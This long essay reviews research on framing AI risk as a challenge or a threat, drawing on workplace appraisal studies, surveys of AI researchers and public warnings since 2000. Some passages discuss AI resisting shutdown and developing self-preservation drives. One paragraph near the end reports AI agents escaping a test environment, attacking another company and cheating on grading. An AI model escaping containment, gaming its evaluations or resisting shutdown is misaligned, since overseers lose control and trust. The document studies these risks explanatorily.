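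The researchers told 31 students that they had done very well, could probably finish in the top 10%, and would earn an extra course credit if they did. They told another 31 that the other participants had done very well, and that anyone in the bottom 10% would have to attend an interview about why they had performed worse. They simply asked the remaining 35 to do the task again. These are the averages before and after the instructions, with appraisals and feelings on a scale from 1 to 4:

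| | Opportunity | Risk | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longest string recalled | 8.42 → 9.03 | 8.16 → 8.35 | 8.57 → 8.49 |
| Challenge appraisal | 2.81 → 2.69 | 2.90 → 2.89 | 2.76 → 2.64 |
| Threat appraisal | 1.15 → 1.10 | 1.16 → 1.39 | 1.24 → 1.26 |
| Positive feeling | 2.60 → 2.46 | 2.64 → 2.35 | 2.12 → 2.13 |

Only the opportunity group clearly improved, by about 0.6 of a digit. The difference in improvement among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). The risk instructions raised threat appraisal, though it stayed near the bottom of the scale. Positive feeling fell in the risk group, but not reliably more than in the other groups.

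Challenge appraisal did not rise in the opportunity group, so it cannot explain that group's better recall. Chen and Qu suggest that bad news changes people's appraisals faster than good news does. Their questions may also explain the lack of a rise. One of the two asked whether the task was "an opportunity for learning", and people learn little from repeating random digits, regardless of the prize.

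The instructions also differed in several ways. The opportunity group received praise and the prospect of a reward, while the risk group received discouragement and the prospect of a penalty. Any of these could have produced the results, and someone writing about AI for the public can offer few of them. The risk instructions had no detectable effect on the men, but this may be chance, since the risk group included only 12 men.

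### An AI that explains its forecasts

Yu, Li and Fan (2023), in *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity*, measured the same two appraisals for AI at work. They asked 375 Chinese workers to imagine a sales executive at a drinks company who works with an AI system that forecasts weekly sales. Of these workers, 191 read a version in which the system gave only its forecast, and 184 read a version in which it also gave information about how it reached the forecast.

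| Average rating (1 to 7) | Forecast only | Forecast explained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Challenge appraisal | 4.80 | 5.34 |
| Threat appraisal | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| Trust | 3.97 | 5.48 |

People saw far more challenge than threat in both systems, although the researchers had expected the opposite for the opaque one. Leaving out the explanation lowered trust by 1.5 points but raised threat appraisal by only about a quarter of a point. People were sensibly reluctant to rely on a system they didn't understand, but they weren't much more afraid of it.

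This is weak evidence about the opacity that worries Amodei. The text left out the reasons for the forecast but gave no sign that the system's makers were unable to supply them. The threat questions were about whether working with AI might reveal a person's weaknesses or damage their self-esteem, not whether the system might do harm. Participants also could not check the explanation, so a plausible but false one might have raised their trust just as much.

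The explanation had less effect on the appraisals of people who said they knew a lot about AI. With or without it, people who claimed more knowledge saw more challenge and less threat, so the figures do not support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that people who know little about AI overestimate its benefits. The deficit model predicts this link between knowledge and appraisal, but people rated their own knowledge, so general self-confidence could also explain it.

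Yu and colleagues then used a mediation model to estimate how much of the extra trust came from the change in appraisals. A mediation model treats one variable as a step between two others. For example, an explanation may make a system seem less threatening, which may make people trust it more. Researchers estimate the size of each link and multiply the two to get the indirect effect. The explanation raised trust by 1.53 points after adjustment for age, gender and education. Higher challenge appraisal accounted for about 0.16 points of this increase and lower threat appraisal for about 0.09, together only about a sixth of the effect.

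### Learning, or protecting what one has

Several 2026 studies use such models to examine what people do when AI threatens their work. Yang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, surveyed 387 Chinese knowledge workers who already used AI agents. Like Witte's "threat", their "threat perception" is risk perception, in this case of the danger to people's jobs and the value of their skills.

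People who saw more risk were also more confident that they could master AI (standardized path coefficient 0.486) and more determined to keep up with it to avoid losing out (0.460). Confidence and this defensive motivation both went with heavier and more inventive use of agents (0.411 and 0.409, respectively). Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives an indirect effect of about 0.2. One of the 13 people the researchers interviewed beforehand described both routes: "Fear pushed me in, but solving problems kept me."

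The survey does not show that fear generally makes people learn. It included only people who had used agents every week for at least six months, which left out anyone whom fear had driven away. Some of the questions about defensive motivation also covered learning AI to avoid unemployment, which is close to the engagement that motivation was meant to predict.

Employees can also protect themselves by keeping what they know from their colleagues. Liu, Gao and Yu (2026), in *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*, surveyed 428 knowledge workers in Shanghai three times, two weeks apart. Those who used generative AI more were slightly more confident in themselves (0.120) but more worried about losing their jobs (0.154). More confident workers shared more knowledge relative to hiding it (0.209), while more worried workers shared less (−0.163). The indirect effects through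 confidence and worry are therefore about +0.025 and −0.025, which cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at their sum would have missed both.

Lu, Ye and Shen (2026) surveyed 420 employees four times between March and June 2025 for *Opportunity and Threat in Parallel*. Employees who used AI more at work saw it as both more of an opportunity (0.406) and more of a threat (0.439). Those who saw more opportunity later made more effort to improve their skills (0.476), while those who saw more threat made less (−0.319).

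This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but they asked committed users how they used agents, while Lu and colleagues asked a broader group about work skills in general. In *AI-induced job crafting*, a review of 15 workplace studies, Qiao (2026) found a pattern closer to that of Lu and colleagues. Employees who saw AI as a challenge tended to reshape their work to use it, and those who saw it as a threat tended to withdraw. However, Qiao left out studies that did not look for a psychological mechanism of this kind, and only one of the 15 was an experiment.

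### Which came first

Yang and colleagues' survey is cross-sectional: it measured everything at one time. They assume that perceived risk builds confidence, which leads to heavier use. But people who use agents all day may become confident, and then notice how much of their own job an agent could do. Multiplying the strengths of the two links gives the same answer for this reversed chain, so a significant indirect effect cannot show which order is correct. Alternatively, a company that adopts AI quickly may give its staff practice, confidence and good reason to worry all at once.

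Repeated surveys help, but not always enough. Lu and colleagues first estimated an indirect effect of AI use on learning of −0.140 through threat and 0.193 through opportunity. When they accounted for how people had appraised AI two months earlier, these estimates shrank to −0.003 and 0.046. People who used AI more felt more threatened, but their sense of threat did not grow any faster. An effect may have been hard to detect because people's sense of threat barely changed over the two months (a correlation of 0.86). Learning may also have influenced how people appraised AI, since those who were already learning more came to see slightly more opportunity in it.

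Yu and colleagues' experiment establishes only part of their mediation model because, as in Roniger's study, only the text was assigned at random. The explanation must have caused the rise in trust, but people may have found the system unthreatening because they trusted it, rather than the other way around.

### Seeing a challenge and a threat at once

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a warning can produce both reactions. They randomly assigned 205 Chinese students to read that AI posed either a high or a low threat to jobs in their intended field. On a seven-point scale, challenge appraisal averaged 4.52 after the high-threat text and 2.98 after the low-threat one. Hindrance appraisal, the judgement that a situation blocks one's goals, averaged 4.64 and 3.33 respectively.

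The result conflicts with the expectation that risk framing produces only a sense of threat and challenge framing only a sense of challenge. It still makes sense, because a student who reads that their future job is safe has little reason to feel challenged.

Zhang and colleagues then surveyed another 458 students. Perceived threat to jobs was associated with both challenge appraisal (0.522) and hindrance appraisal (0.528). It was linked to a stronger intention to look for other worthwhile careers through challenge appraisal (an indirect effect of 0.267), and to a stronger intention to give up the original career through hindrance appraisal (0.292). A student can do both, for example by dropping translation to study law. Students who habitually take the initiative felt more challenged by the perceived threat, but no less obstructed.

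Mixed feelings about AI may be common. In Lu and colleagues' study, employees' ratings of AI as an opportunity and as a threat were almost completely uncorrelated (0.007), so seeing it as an opportunity did not stop people from seeing it as a threat. About 19% of employees scored above the midpoint on both, 23% on opportunity alone, 25% on threat alone and 34% on neither. A questionnaire cannot show whether the 19% felt both at the same moment or alternated between them.

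Feeling little threat from AI can also be a sign of indifference. Song, Hu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Positive or Negative*, sorted 379 first-year students in China into groups with similar attitudes to AI. The group that prepared least for their careers, 37% of the sample, felt comparatively little threat. A much smaller group, about 23 students, was both highly anxious about AI and actively preparing. If the same holds for the danger to society, a challenge framing need not calm people to engage them, and a calm audience may not be paying attention.

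### From one person's career to everyone's safety

Nearly all of these studies ask respondents what AI might do to them personally. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI, instead measures whether people think AI will cause widespread unemployment, manipulate voters, take away control over people's lives or threaten humanity's existence. People's answers about society can differ from their answers about themselves. Li and colleagues cite research in which people generally knew that AI image generators could displace workers but were "oblivious" to the legal risks they themselves ran by using them.

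An employee who fears being replaced can take a course, practise and see whether it helps. However, if a company halves its team of translators, courses may change who stays but not how many. Zhang and colleagues point out that individuals can do little to change the pace of technology. Such a course also offers no protection against a loss of human control over AI. An employee who learns to use agents well has addressed the threat to their career but, if anything, added to the demand for agents. The engagement that Yang and colleagues measured therefore does not show whether people would act to reduce existential risk.

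Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it either. Research on it examines parts of efficacy that researchers studying workplaces can mostly ignore. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* reports that the link between worry and saving energy depends on whether people expect their savings to help. Similarly, most people could write to a politician about AI, but far fewer may believe that their letter would matter.

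People may still act if they think others will act with them. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* distinguishes self-efficacy from collective efficacy (the belief that a group can succeed) and participatory efficacy (the belief that one's own contribution helps the group succeed). According to *The Impact of Efficacy, Values, and Knowledge on Public Preferences*, people who believe that they and their groups can cope with large environmental problems are more engaged with those problems. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic to combat climate change* identifies social norms and government policy as other possible influences on individual action in a shared crisis.

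A message that presents AI risk to the general public as a challenge would therefore have to argue credibly that some group can reduce the danger and that the reader's contribution matters. Praising the reader's abilities, as Chen and Qu's instructions did, would not be enough. None of the workplace studies tests a message about group action, because an employee can learn to use AI whether or not anyone else does.

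The mixture of challenge and threat may not carry over to warnings about advanced AI either. Students and employees may feel challenged by AI because they can do something about their own prospects. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* suggests that students may feel a loss of control when they cannot understand, predict or influence the systems that make decisions about them. Most people are in that position with advanced AI, so a warning about it may make them feel threatened and only slightly challenged.

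## How AI researchers respond to arguments about risk

AI researchers can do more than most people about the danger from advanced AI, since some of them could work on it directly. If the appraisal theories are right, a challenge framing should therefore engage them more than it engages the public. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. The available evidence comes from interviews, two small trials in which researchers read texts about AI risk, and large surveys whose results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

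### Interviews and readings in 2022

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

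The researchers were split on both arguments. Some who rejected them expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or expected testing to catch faults before release. Many believed that governments, companies or society were already dealing with the problem, or soon would be.

Five to six months after the interview, 51% of the researchers said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are large shares for one conversation, but a lasting effect need not mean more concern. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else, and advances in AI during those months could have changed some minds without any interview.

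Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they would like to work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people want. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific question to work on, or some incentive. The others mostly said they had different priorities or the wrong skills, or would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so interest among all 97 was probably lower. The answers fit the appraisal theories fairly well, because even the interested researchers held back until they could see a part of the problem they could work on.

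Gates and colleagues ran a pilot study in which about 28 authors of conference papers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. They gave the highest ratings to essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and the lowest to an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Participants generally preferred technical texts by fellow researchers to philosophical ones. They complained of speculation and an emphasis on fear and existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

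*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on chats, talks and poster sessions, mostly with PhD students. Hobbhahn advised opening with a technical problem, such as systems that people cannot control or whose workings they cannot understand, rather than with existential risk. Academics who heard about extinction first were less likely to take him seriously. He also stopped trying to convert people, and instead explained why some researchers worry and suggested related problems the listener could work on. For example, someone who trained systems by rewarding them could study how to design better rewards.

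This is close to a complete challenge framing, and it includes the efficacy message that public messages usually lack. Yet Hobbhahn found that even academics who agreed the problem was big and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. PhD students need publications, and they knew that many academics did not see AI safety as a serious field. Better wording would not remove that obstacle, but grants and respected journals might.

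### The tone or the claim

One reader of the pilot's results pointed out that the writers the researchers liked best had also claimed less about extinction. Carlsmith and Cotra argued for existential risk most directly and got the lowest ratings. The researchers may have disliked their style or their conclusion.

If researchers ignored style and simply took a point off any text that concludes that AI may wipe out humanity, the ratings would come out in much the same order as in the pilot. In that case, rewriting Carlsmith's talk in Steinhardt's technical manner, with the same conclusion, would not raise its rating.

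Gates and colleagues compared texts in which presentation and content mostly varied together. Separating the effects of the two would take at least four texts. Two would make a modest claim, such as that AI systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, and two would argue that AI may cause extinction, with one of each pair written in a calm, technical style and the other in an alarmed style. If researchers preferred both of the technical texts, presentation would matter, and if they preferred both of the modest ones, content would.

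The pilot has other weaknesses. The same participants went through all the material in a fixed order, so an early text may have affected their view of later ones. Participants also did not report whether any text had changed their estimate of the risk, and a text can be rated highly without doing so, as the decoy in the AI Impacts polls showed.

Hobbhahn's advice avoids part of the problem because it concerns the order of an argument more than its content. A reader asked whether his own poster, which mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans, counted as alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations reached extinction, but only after about half an hour. He thought that people who have never heard how AI could cause extinction assume the speaker wants attention, much as he is sceptical when somebody tells him that fertiliser will end civilisation. If he is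 right, academics object to hearing the conclusion before the mechanism, and a writer can keep the conclusion but put it last. Engagious recommends a similar order for the public.

However, the late mention of extinction may have gone down well because anyone still talking after half an hour is probably already interested. Hobbhahn also compared conversations held over several years, while he was getting better at explaining the subject. A university teacher who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics reported a different experience in a comment on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*: conservative colleagues often responded well to arguments about existential risk, while those on the left preferred to hear about bias, unemployment and concentrated power.

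Leaving out the claim about risk may win over researchers who object to the claim itself, but it doesn't persuade them that the claim is true, and they may go on to work on something else. Hobbhahn saw signs of this among academics, many of whom were keener to redescribe their existing research as safety work than to change it substantially.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind researchers' disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got answers from 111, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are five of them, in shortened form:

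| Statement | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
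| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster the "controllable tool" view of AI. The last two statements belong to the opposite cluster, the "uncontrollable agent" view. Samuel and Wiener had a similar disagreement in 1960.

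Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but correlations between beliefs cannot show that experts fall into two camps. Height and shoe size are also correlated, and most people are somewhere in the middle. Many experts seem to hold mixed views. In the table, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must think both.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency Omohundro described for intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal is. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third of the experts knew at most the name of "the AI alignment problem".

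People who knew AI safety terms were more concerned about risk. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. This resembles the deficit model, except that here the less informed people are less concerned.

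The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²). About 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% of them is about four people. Some of the 25 were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and presumably chose that work because they were concerned. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship programme. Concern about risk may therefore lead experts to learn the terms, and learning them may not change a sceptic's mind.

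Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of them expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but most did not know the usual term for a leading argument that it would.

### Four readings and little change

Field's survey also included a randomised trial, in which each expert read one of four passages and then rated the nine statements again. The first was an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. The second came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future. The third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention existential risk and served as a baseline.

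Concern rose slightly overall, but neither the increase nor the differences between the readings' effects were statistically significant. Experts found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some criticized the reasoning in the readings, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two readings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and few framing effects on any subject are that large. To detect a difference of 0.3 as reliably, Field would have needed about 175 people per reading. Measuring people before and after they read helps somewhat, but not enough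 to make up for the small groups. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect, but not the modest ones that experiments with the public have found.

Field's study also does not show whether presenting the danger as a challenge would engage experts. The four passages differed in author, subject and age as well as tone, and Field did not choose any of them to present the danger as a problem the reader could help solve. The 24 people who dropped out may have been the ones who most disliked being asked about the subject.

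### Asking for a probability and asking for a worry

Surveys of AI researchers also have a framing problem. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

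| Cause named in the question | People | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

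Any catastrophe that results from people losing control of advanced AI also results from AI advances, so the first question covers everything in the second and more, and the second answer should not be higher. Yet the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher for the second question. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a smaller survey in 2022 had found the same pattern. Mentioning a loss of control probably brings to mind a specific way for things to go wrong, so a few words about the mechanism can raise perceived risk even among specialists.

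Other changes of wording had much larger effects. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions also differed in their instructions, but that seems unlikely to justify a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues also describe a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning.

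*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers by a team at University College London in June and July 2024. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%.

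The share for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "disempowerment" (1.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%) separately, although AI Impacts counts severe disempowerment together with extinction. Together with existential risk and alignment, these categories add up to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true share may be lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of the answers about alignment may have concerned ordinary faults. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control.

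The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe for humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Misinformation also topped a list of 11 concerns in the AI Impacts survey, where 86% of researchers said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, though anyone who took a 10% chance of it entirely seriously would surely do so. This suggests that many of the probabilities are guesses that people make when surveyed and seldom think about otherwise. It may also mean that researchers see the danger as remote or as someone else's responsibility. A warning aimed at them would then need to focus less on raising their estimates than on giving them a reason to act on the ones they already have.

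Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about alignment itself, after summarising Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who read the summary, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Presenting the danger as a hard and important problem is therefore not enough to recruit researchers, who have many other hard problems to choose from.

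The ranking of risks also changes with the question format. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts each picked their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and the concentration of power second, with 24%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth when experts rated severity. The five-year limit also favours dangers that already exist.

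The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%. This is far above any median estimate for extinction, as expected for a far smaller disaster, but a headline writer could easily present either number as "the risk from AI".

Estimates from individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Irving was one of 12 current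 and former employees of AI companies interviewed on video by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade concedes that the people who agreed to talk were mainly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

### The case against asking about extinction, and the case for it

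Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire and declined to fill it in. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry, when the field needed careful analysis of each risk and of policies to reduce it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

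O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and excludes other ideas of what the risks are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to only some of the questions. The survey asked everyone to assume that machines would reach that level and then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The three questions about extinction did not include this assumption, and two of them produced the same median of 5%. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but a question that specified a mechanism might well have drawn higher estimates, as the one about loss of control did.

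In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, lead researcher Katja Grace gives two reasons for asking AI researchers directly about existential risk. First, people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it. If that were true, the public could relax, and only a direct question could show that it was false. Second, governments have to decide whether to speed up a technology or restrict it, and every such decision rests on a guess about the future. Grace would rather have thousands of informed people guess openly than leave it to the hidden guesses of a few officials.

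Grace also answers the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. But Grace admits that experts' forecasts are inconsistent, and that many may not have meant literal extinction. Headlines about the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore go beyond what the researchers said.

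AI Impacts in turn criticises the London survey for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The 7.6% figure is the fairer comparison because the 15% also includes some people who did not finish. Only AI Impacts paid participants. In both surveys, the great majority of people invited did not reply.

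Answers to a direct question are good evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss existential risk, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. Answers to an open question are better evidence of what researchers are thinking about. Neither kind of survey can replace the careful analysis that Dietterich wants. Results also depend on how respondents are chosen as well as how questions are worded. Even before the event, the Harvard audience gave far higher answers than AI researchers to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question.

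### Whether new abilities change more minds than wording

Perhaps the wording of an argument has little effect on researchers, and they change their minds when AI does something they did not expect. Hobbhahn found that conversations about safety had become much easier over about three years, partly because AI had become good enough for people to imagine the danger. He also noticed that academics who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform the world soon. Another commenter on his post thought that recent progress had made academics more open to the subject. But Hobbhahn also listed other possible reasons the conversations got easier, including his own better explanations, his higher status as a PhD student, and the growing number of respected academics who shared his concerns.

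Surveys and interviews support the link between how capable researchers expect AI to become and how much they worry about it. In the London survey, about 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's, was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the arguments about risk nearly always expected AGI to arrive eventually, though many who expected it rejected the arguments. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

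The AI Impacts surveys are a better test because they repeated the same questions while AI improved. The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey came after both ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, includes those results.

| Survey | Even odds of machines better at every task | Extinction or severe disempowerment, median | Mean |
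|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but their estimates of existential risk hardly changed. On the question about loss of control, the mean fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Two widely publicised open letters had also warned about AI in 2023, so neither AI's new abilities nor the public warnings about risk made researchers as a group noticeably more pessimistic. By 2024 the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far.

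These surveys did not follow the same people. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues afterwards, and only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed moderate changes. Still, if new abilities had strongly affected perceived risk, the surveys should have shown a change after ChatGPT came out.

The last of these surveys is now two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Two well-known forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures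 Project, a forecasting group, reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

Patel and the AI Futures Project both say they changed their views because of events and measurements, not a better-worded argument. This gives some support to the rival explanation, although people naturally prefer to credit evidence rather than eloquence for changing their minds. But both changes are more about when powerful AI will arrive than how dangerous it will be. Patel is also not an AI researcher, and the AI Futures Project was already known for its warnings.

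Some researchers have changed what they say about the risk itself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Even this change may partly reflect when researchers expect powerful AI to arrive. Suppose someone has always put the chance of catastrophe at 20% once powerful AI exists. When they expected such AI in 2045, they would have seen almost no risk in the next five years. If they now expect it in 2028, they would put the five-year risk at about 20%, although their opinion of the danger has not changed.

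A small October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews hints at what researchers in general now think. It asked 103 of them whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is unclear how much of this is new.

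AI's new abilities and the wording of an argument may also combine to persuade researchers. In the 2022 studies, researchers asked for evidence and for examples of the danger in existing systems, which writers could seldom supply then but can now. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was graded and to cheat on it. A writer who opens with this incident follows Hobbhahn's advice to begin with a technical problem, and also presents evidence that did not exist in 2022. If researchers find the result more persuasive than the texts in Gates's pilot, the incident may explain more of the difference than the style does. Separating the two effects would require a study that presents the incident to researchers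 in both a risk framing and a challenge framing, and compares their responses with those of researchers who read the same arguments without it.

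## How AI risk has been presented in public since 2000, and the dispute over it

People who warn the public about AI rarely test their wording first. Since 2000 they have published essays, open letters, a research agenda and a book. In 2015 and 2016 computer scientists mostly presented the danger as a challenge, but since 2023 the best-known documents have presented it as a risk. Several people have put their names to documents of both kinds.

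### Relinquishment and reassurance

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in *Wired* magazine. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. Small groups might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030, and he quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%.

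Joy rejected two technical escapes. Settling other planets would abandon most people, and an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines might itself attack living things. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as laboratories, and scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Even this essay presents one part of the task as a challenge, because Joy called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one".

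Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the futurist website Extropy.org, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of not knowing the earlier literature. Others had already told Joy that his worries were not new. No government gave up any of the three technologies, but this is poor evidence against his wording, because he was asking for an enormous sacrifice from industries that expected to make a great deal of money.

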